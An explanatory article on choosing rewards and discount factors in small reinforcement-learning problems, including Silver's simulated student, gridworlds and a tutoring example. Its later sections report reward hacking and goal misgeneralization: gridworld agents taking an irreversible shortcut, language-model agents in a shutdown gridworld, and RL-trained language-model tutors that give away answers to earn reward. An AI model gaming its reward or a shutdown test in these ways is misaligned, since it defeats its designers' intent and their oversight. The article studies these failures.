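# Choosing reward values in small agent examples: immediate and delayed payoffs, from a simulated student to gridworlds

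## What is a reward, and how does an agent weigh rewards over time?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting. After each action, its surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. Nobody tells the agent which action is correct, but someone has to choose the rewards, and that choice determines whether the agent takes a small payoff now or accepts a penalty to get a larger payoff later. In toy problems with only a few situations, such as a simulated student who can study, scroll Facebook, sleep or go to the pub, you can work out by hand which behaviour the rewards favour.

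### States, actions and returns

The usual model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, rewards, and a discount factor, explained below. The "Markov" assumption is that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. McIlraith and Valenzano (2016) conclude in *An Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, lecture slides adapted from David Silver's, that anyone who knows the state can throw the history away. The designer therefore has to include in the state everything that matters later, such as a robot's battery charge.

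A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can assign one action to each state or give each action a probability. One run of the task is an episode, and the state in which it stops is a terminal state. Some tasks never stop. In their Edinburgh lecture slides, *Markov Decision Processes*, Albrecht and Herrmann (2024) give the example of monitoring servers. They cover both kinds of task with one formula by treating a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself and always gives a reward of 0.

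The reward is the designer's contribution. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a recent textbook, calls it part of the model and "not a fact of nature". What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. One of Bista's exercises uses an episode with the rewards 2, 0 and 5. At γ = 0.5, its return is 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.25. At γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce a reward, and the return is 7. At γ = 0, only the first reward counts, so the return is 2, and an agent with this setting is myopic. If agents with these three settings could instead take a single reward of 3 and end the episode, only the myopic one would accept.

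### The discount factor and the effective horizon

The discount factor γ determines how far ahead an agent looks. A reward of 1 on every step forever gives a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 10, the same as ten undiscounted rewards, so the agent has an effective horizon of about 10 steps. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is about 100 steps. The same sum shows that if no single reward exceeds r_max, no return can exceed r_max/(1−γ). According to Albrecht and Herrmann, people most often choose a γ between 0.95 and 0.99, which corresponds to horizons of 20 to 100 steps.

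The horizon is a rule of thumb, not a cut-off. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and later steps carry the other 35%. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines the horizon more strictly as the number of steps that hold all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. With ε at 5% and γ at 0.9, that comes to 29 steps. The thesis also notes that this kind of discounting is time consistent, which means the agent's relative weighting of two future rewards stays the same as they draw nearer, so the passage of time alone never gives it a reason to drop a plan.

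Several arguments support discounting. Without it, an endless task can have an infinite return, and two policies with infinite returns cannot be ranked. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. A reward k steps after the next one then arrives with probability γᵏ, and the discounted return is the expected total reward. McIlraith and Valenzano add that early money earns interest, and that people and animals prefer earlier rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) likewise interprets γ as an interest rate, the probability of surviving another step, or a way to keep the sum finite.

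If γ represents a real chance that the task will end, it is part of the problem, but if a designer includes it for convenience, it can change which policy is best and so alter the task unintentionally. A designer can also use discounting only in training. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of test problems on small grids and scored them without discounting, but the agents they trained did discount, to help them learn.

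### Value, and how to compute it

A reward belongs to a single step. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy, and the value of an action is the expected return from taking it now and following the policy afterwards. The step with the higher reward often doesn't lead to the state with the higher value. Bista puts confusing reward with value first among the practical pitfalls of the subject.

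The method for computing values rests on one observation about the return. Everything after the first term of G contains at least one factor of γ, so G equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Now suppose the agent acts as well as possible from the next step on. The value of an action is then its expected reward plus γ times the best value of wherever it leads, averaged over the possible next states. The best value of the present state is the largest of these numbers. In symbols, with v∗ for the best attainable value, r(s, a) for the expected reward of action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that s′ comes next:

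v∗(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v∗(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the Bellman optimality equation, and each state has one. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action that attains the maximum.

When a task runs only forwards, the equations are easy to solve from the end. Take, as an illustration, a workshop robot with a metal part that is either rough or polished:

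| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | Sell | 3 | Episode ends |
| Rough | Polish | −1 | Part is polished |
| Polished | Sell | 6 | Episode ends |
| Polished | Scrap | 0 | Episode ends |

The end is worth 0, so a polished part is worth the larger of 6 and 0, which is 6. A rough part is worth the larger of 3 (sell) and −1 + 6γ (polish). At γ = 0.9, polishing is worth 4.4, so the robot polishes. At γ = 0.5, polishing is worth 2, so the robot sells the part rough. The two options are equal at γ = 2/3.

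Suppose the designer, worried that the robot might drop things, adds a third action for the rough part. Waiting gives a reward of 0.5 for keeping the part safe and changes nothing else. The values can no longer be worked out backward from a last state, because waiting returns the robot to the same state. If waiting is best, the value v of a rough part must satisfy v = 0.5 + γv, so v = 0.5/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 that is 5, which is more than the 4.4 for polishing, so the optimal policy is to hold a rough part forever. A less far-sighted robot, with γ = 0.8, polishes the part, because waiting then has a value of 2.5 and polishing 3.8.

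In larger problems with loops, all the equations have to hold at once. The maximum makes them non-linear, so the usual approach is to start from a guess and apply the equations repeatedly until the values settle. A fixed policy removes the maximum, so linear algebra gives the exact values, though McIlraith and Valenzano note that the work grows with the cube of the number of states. Methods such as Q-learning estimate the values from experience when the transition probabilities are unknown.

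### Objective, reward and policy

The robot that waits forever is following the best policy for its rewards, but the designer wanted polished parts. It is easy to confuse the true objective (polished parts, sold), the reward that stands in for it (the numbers in the table and the 0.5 for waiting), and the policy the agent ends up with. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) separates the three in its formal model. A designer has preferences r∗, which are too complex to specify exactly. The agent optimises a proxy reward r̂ that only approximates them, and it then chooses a policy, which produces an outcome.

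Leike and colleagues made the same separation measurable. Each of their gridworlds has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which scores what the designers wanted. In one gridworld, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 on every step. A box stands in the way, and taking the short route pushes it to a spot where the agent cannot move it back. The performance function subtracts 5 for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for one in a corner. The reward doesn't depend on the box, so the policy that earns the most reward takes the short route.

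Things can go wrong between the objective and the reward, or between the reward and the policy. An agent that exploits the first gap is reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a formal test: a proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, it ranks the one that is worse by the true reward strictly higher. Waiting for ever and polishing before selling are such a pair for the workshop robot at γ = 0.9. The second gap means that an agent can learn from a correct reward and still behave badly, because some other goal called for much the same behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies this failure, called goal misgeneralization.

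A policy can also serve the objective by accident. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and gave them to language models. In one, a cell in a corridor shuts the agent down half the time, and the designers want the agent neither to seek nor to avoid the shutdown. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.27 on the hidden performance score, about the maximum, with a visible reward of −1.64. In its written reasoning, the model treated the shutdown cell as an item to collect. So a good score on the true objective does not prove that the agent has understood it.

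### Rewarding the goal and not the method

The standard advice on choosing rewards, which Albrecht and Herrmann pass on to their students, is to let the reward specify the goal and leave the agent to work out how to reach it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Rewarding it only for winning removes the incentive to do this. But an agent that gets no reward until the very end may take a long time to learn anything, and Albrecht and Herrmann allow that careful reward design can speed up learning.

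*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example with three states to show how little it takes to go wrong. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε. It then enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to a goal state with a large reward M. From the goal it returns to the common state. Success is measured by the long-run average reward per step.

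With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Suppose the designer changes the reward there from −1 to +1 because the agent must pass through that state to reach the goal. A round now earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The best policy under the new reward is to stay there forever, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

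The mistake is to confuse reward with value. The intermediate state is valuable only because of what comes next. Marklund and colleagues define a proxy that mixes the true reward and the value of each state in the proportions 1 − β and β. They prove that for any fixed β above 0, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce the same collapse. This happens because the agent cannot revisit the goal often but can occupy the valuable, unrewarding state all the time. The proof covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in richer settings that share these two features, which seems plausible, but they leave the general theorem to future work.

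### Why small examples

This kind of argument only works with a problem small enough to solve completely. When a large system misbehaves, the cause could be the reward, too little training, poor exploration or a bug, and it is hard to tell which. In a three-state problem, the designer can compute the value of every action exactly. If the optimal policy is bad, the reward is at fault, and more training will not help. If the optimal policy is good but the trained agent does something else, the fault is in the learning.

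Leike and colleagues chose gridworlds of at most ten cells by ten for much the same reason: the learning problem is very simple, and the experiments have few confounding factors. Çağatan and Zhao returned to them nine years later because most known cases of reward hacking in recent language models were discovered only after the fact, in systems too large, costly or proprietary for outsiders to retrain. Leike and colleagues describe their gridworlds as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves on a ten-by-ten grid is unlikely to do better in the real world. Passing the checks is much weaker evidence, and does not establish how a large system will behave.

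## When does a simulated student choose to study?

In his 2015 reinforcement learning course at University College London, David Silver used the running example of a student with three classes to get through and several ways to avoid them. Other teachers have reused it since. The example has five states and eight actions, few enough to solve on paper, and the discount factor determines whether the student ever starts the classes.

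### The choices and their rewards

The slides that McIlraith and Valenzano adapted from Silver's give the problem as a diagram. The same information fits in a table:

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | Study | −2 | Class 2 |
| Class 1 | Facebook | −1 | Facebook |
| Facebook | Keep scrolling | −1 | Facebook |
| Facebook | Quit | 0 | Class 1 |
| Class 2 | Study | −2 | Class 3 |
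| Class 2 | Sleep | 0 | Episode ends |
| Class 3 | Study | +10 | Episode ends |
| Class 3 | Pub | +1 | Class 1, 2 or 3, with probability 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 |

Only going to the pub has an uncertain outcome. According to the blog EFAVDB, which published code for the example, the class the student ends up in depends on how reckless the student was that evening.

In the first two classes, avoiding work gives the better immediate reward. Opening Facebook gives −1 and sleeping gives 0, while studying gives −2. In Class 3, studying gives the better immediate reward because it brings the reward for passing at once. A myopic student, with γ = 0, would study in Class 3 but never gets there. She opens Facebook in Class 1, quits because quitting gives a reward of 0, returns to Class 1 and opens Facebook again.

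### Solving it backwards

When γ is 1, a delayed reward counts as much as an immediate one. The pub and Facebook both lead back to earlier states, so you can't compute the values simply by working backwards from the end. But you can guess a policy, compute its values and check whether any other action would do better. The natural guess is that the student studies in every class and quits Facebook whenever she is on it.

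Under that policy, Class 3 is worth 10, Class 2 is worth −2 + 10 = 8, and Class 1 is worth −2 + 8 = 6. Facebook is also worth 6, because quitting has a reward of 0 and leads to Class 1.

Then come the alternatives. Sleeping in Class 2 gives 0, against 8 for studying. Opening Facebook in Class 1 gives −1 + 6 = 5, against 6. Scrolling for one more step also gives 5, against 6 for quitting. The pub gives its reward of 1 plus the average value of the classes it leads to:

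1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 9.4

Studying in Class 3 gives 10, so going to the pub is also worse. No change improves on the guessed policy, so it is optimal.

The slides mistakenly give the pub's value as 8.4, which leaves out the immediate reward of 1 that their own equation for the value of an action includes. The error doesn't change the policy, but it makes the pub look much worse than it is. A trip to the pub gains 1 and loses an average of 1.6 through repeated classes. There is a 20% chance of repeating two classes, which loses 4, and a 40% chance of repeating one, which loses 2. The pub is therefore worse than studying by only 0.6, so a designer who raised its reward slightly could change the student's choice.

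### A student who acts at random

For comparison, the slides also give the values for a student who picks one of the two available actions with equal probability in every state, again at γ = 1:

| State | Optimal policy | Random policy |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 6 | −1.3 |
| Class 2 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Class 3 | 10 | 7.4 |
| Facebook | 6 | −2.3 |

The two students face identical rewards, so the difference comes entirely from their policies. It is largest on Facebook and in Class 1. A random student in Class 1 opens Facebook once, on average, before she studies. She loses an average of 2 points per visit, 1 for opening Facebook and 1 for further scrolling. She loses another 2 for studying, so getting from Class 1 to Class 2 loses her 4 points on average, compared with 2 for the optimal student. In Class 2 she then has an even chance of going to sleep. Starting from Class 1, she passes the course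 about 38% of the time, while the optimal student always passes.

These values are averages, and single runs vary widely. EFAVDB sampled several runs of a student who acts at random. In one, she started in Class 1, took five steps on Facebook with a reward of −1 each, studied once and fell asleep in Class 2, for a total of −7. In another, she started on Facebook, quit at once and studied three times in a row, for a total of 6, which is the best expected total from that start. A third run also started on Facebook and included five penalized steps there, a night at the pub and a repeat of Class 2, but still ended in a pass, for a total of 0.

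The slides first present a version without choices, in which fixed probabilities determine where the student goes next. Passing is a separate state with a reward of 10, and Class 3 has a reward of −2 like the other classes. Once on Facebook, the student has a 90% chance of staying there at each step. At γ = 1, the value of Class 1 is −13 and the value of Facebook is −23. At γ = 0.9, the value of Class 1 is only −5.0, because discounting reduces the weight of later penalties from long stretches on Facebook. For the student who can choose, raising γ from 0.9 to 1 increases the value of Class 1 from 4.3 to 6, because there is a good reward ahead and her policy reaches it.

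The fixed-probability version is still used for teaching. Flageat (2023), in *Lab Assignment 1*, an exercise sheet from Imperial College London, set γ at 1/2 and asked for the returns of two histories. In one, the student spends three steps on Facebook, goes back to Class 1, moves on to Class 2 and falls asleep. In the other, she takes all three classes, goes to the pub, repeats Class 3 and passes. Without discounting, the first history totals −9 and the second +3. At γ = 1/2 the returns are about −3.06 and −3.19, so the student who fell asleep gets a slightly higher return than the one who passed. The reward of 10 for passing comes on the sixth step, where it is weighted by 1/32 and adds only 0.31 to the return.

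### How patient must the student be?

The slides solve the decision problem only at γ = 1. The illustration here keeps the rewards in the first table fixed and varies γ. In Class 3, the student always chooses to study. Studying there is worth 10 at any discount factor because the reward is immediate, and the pub is always worth less.

In Class 2, studying gives a reward of −2 now and a value of 10 one step later, so it is worth −2 + 10γ. Sleeping is worth 0. The student studies if γ is at least 0.2.

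Class 1 takes more work. If the student studies all the way through, she pays 2 now and 2 in the next step, and collects 10 in the step after that:

−2 − 2γ + 10γ²

The alternative is to avoid the course. The cheapest way to do so is to open Facebook, quit immediately and open it again, because quitting is free and every second step then costs nothing. This pattern costs 1 now, 1 after two steps, 1 after four, and so on for ever:

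−1 − γ² − γ⁴ − … = −1/(1−γ²)

The two expressions are equal at γ ≈ 0.401. Below that value, the student alternates between Class 1 and Facebook; above it, she studies.

Comparing studying with avoiding the course for ever gives the same answer as comparing it with scrolling once and then studying. If v is the value of studying from Class 1, one detour through Facebook followed by studying is worth −1 + γ²v. Studying at once is better when v > −1 + γ²v, which rearranges to v > −1/(1−γ²). If one detour is worth taking, so is another afterwards, since the student is back in the same state with the same choice.

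Here are the values at a few discount factors:

| γ | Class 2: study (sleeping = 0) | Class 1: study to the end | Class 1: avoid the course for ever | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.0 | −2.10 | −1.01 | Avoid Class 1; sleep in Class 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | −1.70 | −1.10 | Avoid Class 1; study in Class 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.50 | −1.33 | Study in every class |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 1.50 | −1.96 | Study in every class |
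| 0.9 | 7.0 | 4.30 | −5.26 | Study in every class |
| 1 | 8.0 | 6.00 | No finite value | Study in every class |

The row for γ = 0.3 differs from the others because the student would continue a course but never start one. This holds for any γ between 0.2 and 0.401. From Class 2, the pass is one step away and worth 3 to her, which exceeds the penalty of 2 for the class. From Class 1, the pass is two steps away and worth only 0.9, while the penalties for the two classes total 2.6. Once she is in Class 2, the penalty for Class 1 no longer affects her choice.

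Her discounting is time consistent, so this is not a change of mind. In Class 1 she never intends to start. Modeling someone who keeps planning to begin tomorrow requires a different kind of discounting, with a present bias. In this range, a designer who only ever started the simulation in Class 2 would see a diligent student and might wrongly conclude that the reward values work.

At γ = 0.5 the student starts the course even though her return from it is negative, because her other option is worse and she can't leave Class 1 without a penalty. The return from studying becomes positive only above γ ≈ 0.558, where 10γ² exceeds 2 + 2γ. If the designer added a "stay at home" action to Class 1 that gave a reward of 0 and ended the episode immediately, every student with a γ between 0.401 and 0.558 would choose it instead of studying. The optimal policy would change even though the course and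 its rewards stayed the same, because the best action depends on which other actions are available.

All these thresholds are low. Even the highest, 0.558, corresponds to an effective horizon of little more than two steps. At 0.95, the bottom of the usual range, studying from Class 1 is worth about 5.1 and is clearly the better choice. This depends on the course being so short, because with more classes before the pass, the same discount factor would reduce the reward for passing by more.

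### The Party Problem

*AI PA3*, a programming assignment posted on GitHub, uses an earlier simulated student than Silver's and credits it to Rich Sutton of the University of Alberta, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto. The student must have a good time and stay in good academic standing. She is rested or tired, and her homework is done or undone. She can party, rest or study, but not every action is available in every state. Some actions have uncertain results, and the episode ends in a terminal state.

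The states in Sutton's problem include fatigue and unfinished work, so what the student did earlier can affect what she can do later without breaking the Markov assumption. Silver's states are mostly places, so a student who reaches Class 3 after two nights at the pub is in exactly the same position as one who went straight there.

Barto's class at the University of Massachusetts worked on this example under the name "Party Problem". UMass Amherst's *Homework 5* (2011) first asked students to simulate 50 episodes of a random policy and compare the average return with state values they had worked out by hand. It then asked them to train an agent with Sarsa, a learning algorithm similar to Q-learning. To get good performance, they had to tune the learning rate, the probability of trying a random action, and γ. They also had to explain why the method fails when any of these is too large or too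 small, and describe what different values of γ represent in the real world.

The request to tune γ can conflict with the request to interpret it. If γ represents a trait of the student, such as her impatience, tuning it for performance changes which student is being modelled. The first half of the assignment defines an episode's return as the undiscounted sum of its rewards. If that sum also measures performance, γ is only a training aid, and any value that leads to the best undiscounted behaviour is acceptable. In Silver's problem, any value above 0.401 would qualify, since the optimal policy is the same from there up to 1, and the designer could choose whichever made learning easiest. With γ at 0.3, the student would keep circling between Class 1 and Facebook, and her undiscounted total would fall without limit.

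Even in Silver's small problem, the same discount factor can describe different situations. A student with γ = 0.3 may be very impatient, or she may care equally about all her rewards and believe that the college has a 70% chance of closing after every step. She refuses to start Class 1 in both cases, so a designer cannot tell from her policy alone which one applies. In the second case she is right not to start, given her belief, and a designer who "corrected" her by raising γ would make her accept the negative rewards of classes that she will probably never finish.

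*AI PA3* avoids the issue by fixing γ at 0.99, both when students compute the optimal policy and when their program learns it from experience.

### Where the numbers come from

All of these calculations start from rewards that somebody made up. *Markov Decision Process (MDP)*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the example of a robot on its way to a green house to explain that a large reward marks an action as more useful for reaching the goal and a small one as less useful. Taken as a general rule, this confuses reward with value. Studying in Class 1 ties with studying in Class 2 for the lowest reward in the whole problem, yet it is the only way to get from Class 1 to a pass.

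EFAVDB is more guarded, and writes that the rewards have "hopefully" been designed to capture what the student is really after. At γ = 1, any reward above 2 for passing produces the same optimal policy. With a reward of 3, the student would still study in every class and finish with a total of −1, so her optimal behavior would not reveal whether a pass was worth 3, 10 or 1,000. The 10 is meaningful only relative to the other rewards. It makes passing worth five times the effort of a class, but doubling every reward in the table would double every value and leave all the choices unchanged.

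The −1 for scrolling is harder to defend. Students presumably open Facebook because they enjoy it, or at least enjoy it more than the class. If scrolling had a reward of 0, the student would start the course only above γ ≈ 0.558. If it had a reward of +1, she would never start at any γ. At γ = 0.9, endless scrolling would be worth 10 to her and the course 4.3. At γ = 0.5, scrolling would be worth 2 and the course −0.5. Making her more patient would not get her to start, because a higher γ also raises the value of endless small rewards.

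Changing one reward by 2 turns a student who passes into one who scrolls for ever, and the Bellman equations give a correct optimal policy in both cases. The right number depends on whose objective the reward is meant to express. A college that wants its students to pass might give scrolling a negative reward. The student might give it a positive one because she enjoys it, even if she regrets it later, which the model can't represent. The model also leaves out the possibility of failing the exam, any benefit from what she learned in the classes, and any value in the company at the pub beyond its single point. Sutton's version adds tiredness and homework, but the designer still has to decide how to weigh a good party against academic standing.

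## How do the size of a payoff, its delay and the discount factor trade off?

The simulated student studies only when γ is above a threshold, and most choices between a payoff now and a payoff later work in the same way. A reward R that arrives after n steps adds γⁿR to the return, so it beats a reward r now if

γⁿR > r

To be worth more than a reward of r now, a reward n steps away must exceed r/γⁿ. For r = 1 and a delay of 50 steps, the later reward must exceed 1.65 at γ = 0.99 and 194 at γ = 0.9.

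By the same formula, the longest delay an agent will accept is ln(R/r)/ln(1/γ) steps. At a given γ, each doubling of R adds the same number of steps, about 7 at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99. Rewards have to grow exponentially with delay to compensate for it, so for distant goals it is usually easier to raise γ. In the University of Washington's *CSE 473 AU22 Homework 3* (2022), students work out how many squares to insert between Pacman and the reward for studying before Pacman gives up on it. The rewards are 16 and 64, and the extra delay that cancels this fourfold advantage is 2 steps at γ = 0.5, about 13 at γ = 0.9 and about 138 at γ = 0.99.

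### Competing with a reward that never stops

A small reward is much harder to beat if the agent can collect it on every step for ever. It is then worth r/(1−γ), and the later payoff wins only if

γⁿR > r/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.99, n = 50 and r = 1, R must exceed about 165. The table shows the payoff needed after 50 steps at other discount factors.

| γ | R needed to beat 1 now | R needed to beat 1 on every step for ever |
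|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 194 | 1,940 |
| 0.95 | 13.0 | 260 |
| 0.98 | 2.75 | 137 |
| 0.99 | 1.65 | 165 |
| 0.999 | 1.05 | 1,051 |

In the middle column, raising γ always favors the later payoff. In the last column, it does so only up to about γ = 0.98, because beyond that the endless reward gains value faster than the distant one. The exact turning point is γ = n/(n+1), where the effective horizon is one step longer than the delay. The agent won't wait for a payoff of 100 at any discount factor, and it waits for 150 only when γ is between about 0.971 and 0.987.

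These figures assume that the agent has to give up the small reward permanently. If it can resume collecting the small reward after the large payoff, it misses only 51 small rewards, and at γ = 0.99 any R above about 66 is enough. A designer who can't remove a steady small reward may be able to let the agent return to it.

### Forks where patience reverses the choice twice

An agent's preferred choice can reverse twice as γ rises, even without an endless reward. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example called the hazard fork. The left branch gives 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted agent goes left because it barely counts the 50. An agent with a γ of 0.5 goes right because the return there is 12.5. A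 far-sighted agent goes left again because it gives the loss nearly as much weight as the gain. A designer who tested only γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8 would see the agent go left both times and might wrongly conclude that γ made no difference.

In their other example, the trap-jackpot fork, the better branch changes only once. The left branch again gives 10, while the values they list for the right branch fit 200γ⁴, a jackpot of 200 after four steps. The two branches are equal at γ ≈ 0.473. Samiei and colleagues put the switch at 0.5, but in their table the jackpot branch is already worth 12.5 at that point.

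The better of two options can reverse only at a discount factor where their returns cross. By Descartes' rule of signs, a theorem about polynomials, the number of crossings is at most the number of sign changes in the step-by-step differences between their rewards, ignoring zeros. In the jackpot fork the differences are −10, 0, 0, 0 and 200, which allows one crossing. In the hazard fork they are −10, 50 and −50, which allows two. An option that consists only of a sacrifice followed by a benefit has at most one threshold, and waiting always has the higher return above it.

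With longer sequences, there is no limit to how many times the best action can switch as the discount factor changes. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that, for any even number of discount factors chosen between 0 and 1, there is a two-action problem in which the best action switches at each one. Their construction adds a state for each chosen discount factor and solves for the rewards that make the two actions' returns equal there.

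### Adding the same number to every reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no choices, as in the student problem, but adding a constant b to all of them can change the best policy completely. Over an episode of T steps, it adds

b(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = b(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ)

In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to every reward raises the value of every policy by b/(1−γ), so their ranking stays the same. When some actions end the episode, a positive constant favours policies that prolong it, and a negative one favours policies that finish quickly.

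Suppose the designer of the student problem adds 3 to every reward to avoid negative numbers. Scrolling on Facebook for ever now gives a reward of 2 per step, for a return of 20 at γ = 0.9. Studying through to the pass returns only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 13 = 12.4. The student can do even better by alternately opening and quitting Facebook, which gives rewards of 2 and 3 in turn and a return of 24.7. Even in Class 3, where passing now gives an immediate reward of 13, the optimal action is to go to the pub, because passing would end the episode and stop further rewards. At this discount factor, adding a constant of just over 1.3 is enough to stop her taking the course. Subtracting 8 from every reward instead makes it optimal to end the episode quickly, so she studies in Class 1 only to reach Class 2 and fall asleep there.

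A gridworld from the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 06* has the same two extremes. A robot on a small grid moves in its intended direction 80% of the time and slips to one side or the other 20% of the time. A green square gives +1, a red square gives −1, and reaching either one ends the game. The discount factor is 0.8. Students find the best policy when all the remaining squares give +2, and again when they give −2.

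With +2 per step, wandering forever is worth 2/(1−0.8) = 10. A robot next to the green square would get only 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 by stepping into it, so it heads away from both exits. With −2 per step, each extra step lowers the return so much that the robot may prefer the red square. Ignoring slips, from the ordinary square directly to the left of red, two moves from green, entering red returns −2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −2.8, while going to green returns −2 − 1.6 + 0.64 = −2.96. The chance of slipping doesn't change that choice.

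Simple algebra gives the range of rewards for ordinary squares that would have made the robot go to green. The robot prefers entering green to wandering for ever if the reward for an ordinary square is less than 1 × (1−γ) = 0.2. Red is most tempting from the square directly below it, which is four moves from green. Without slips, a robot there still heads for green if the reward for an ordinary square is more than about −0.62. Both of the exercise's values are far outside this range, which makes them useful for teaching.

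A small step cost is a common way to encourage an agent to finish, and discounting already has the same effect. If the only reward is R at the goal, and reaching the goal is the only way for the episode to end, then

γⁿR = R − (1−γ)R(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

The agent behaves as if it received R at the start and then had (1−γ)R subtracted at each step until it reached the goal. With R = 100 and γ = 0.99, that is a penalty of 1 per step. A designer who discounts and also adds a step penalty is penalizing delay twice.

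Constants can also cause trouble when a program infers rewards from people. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a case in which the inferred rewards fit people's preferences between pieces of behaviour equally well whatever constant is added to them. In tasks of varying length, this arbitrary constant can determine whether ending the episode is desirable. One solution is to fix the zero point by adding endless steps with a reward of 0 after the end of the episode in the training data.

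Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built a pair of three-state tests to find programs with this fault. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or it can leave and end the episode. In one version every reward is +1, so staying is best, and in the other every reward is −1, so leaving is best. They tested three implementations of GAIL, an imitation-learning method. Two matched the expert when staying was right but did worse than random when leaving was right. The third succeeded only when leaving was right. If they had used only one version of the task, at least one implementation would have scored well for the wrong reason. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these faults survival bias and termination bias, and traces both to the terminal state's implicit reward of 0.

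Adding a constant to every reward can affect learning as well as the optimal policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent adjusted the settings of a search algorithm that had to solve a problem as fast as possible. Adding between 1 and 5 to every reward always made the search slower, and for problem sizes above 50 the agent failed completely. Negative constants always did better than positive ones. A positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the search, but this may explain only part of the difference, because negative constants also made the agent change its policy more often and explore more.

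### A tutor that never teaches

In the next example, a tutoring program chooses exercises for a novice, trading off a steady payoff against an uncertain later one. It earns 1 for every correct answer. The novice gets easy items right 90% of the time but learns nothing from them. She gets only 30% of hard items right, but each one gives her a 20% chance of mastering the subject. Once she has mastered it, she answers 95% of all items correctly.

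Easy items for ever are worth 0.9/(1−γ). Mastery is worth M = 0.95/(1−γ). The value V of giving hard items until she masters the subject satisfies

V = 0.3 + γ(0.2M + 0.8V)

| γ | Easy items for ever | Hard items until mastery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | 90.0 | 91.9 |

At γ = 0.9 the program never teaches her anything, and at γ = 0.99 it does. Teaching her and giving her only easy exercises have equal value at γ ≈ 0.984, an effective horizon of 61 items. That is much longer than the five hard items mastery takes on average, because the gain from mastery is small. During those five items the program gets 0.6 fewer correct answers per item than it would with easy exercises, or 3 fewer in total. After mastery it gets only 0.05 more per item, so it needs another 60 items to make up the loss.

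The designer can get the program to teach without raising γ. A reward of 1.3 for a correct answer to a hard item makes hard items worth 9.3 at γ = 0.9, slightly more than the 9 for easy ones. The designer could also give no reward during practice and reward the score on a final test instead. On a test of hard items, the novice still gets 30% after ten easy items, but after ten hard ones she has an 89% chance of having mastered the subject and an expected score of about 88%. The test comes after the same number of steps either way, so γ scales both returns by the same factor, and hard items have the higher return at any γ above 0.

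This only works if the test measures learning and the program has no easier way to raise the score. A language model used as a tutor can raise it by giving away the answer. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained such tutors on a simulated student, a smaller language model that makes real mistakes in mathematics. An earlier method tested the student on the same problem with the tutor's words still visible, so telling the answer was the easiest way to earn reward. Macina and colleagues instead tested the student on a new variant of the problem and hid the tutor's words. The reward is the student's improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement, so a student who rises from 40% to 70% earns the tutor 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

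The better test removed the benefit of giving the solution away but didn't penalize it. A tutor trained with this reward alone still gave the solution away in 61% of dialogues, with about the same measured gain. Macina and colleagues therefore replaced the reward with a fixed penalty whenever the tutor said something false or gave the solution away. With the full reward, their largest tutor more than doubled how often it pushed students to justify their answers, although the reward had no term for this behaviour. It also largely stopped using methods that fade support, such as assigning independent work. The benefit of fading support comes after the dialogue about a single problem, when the episode has already ended, so no value of γ can give it weight.

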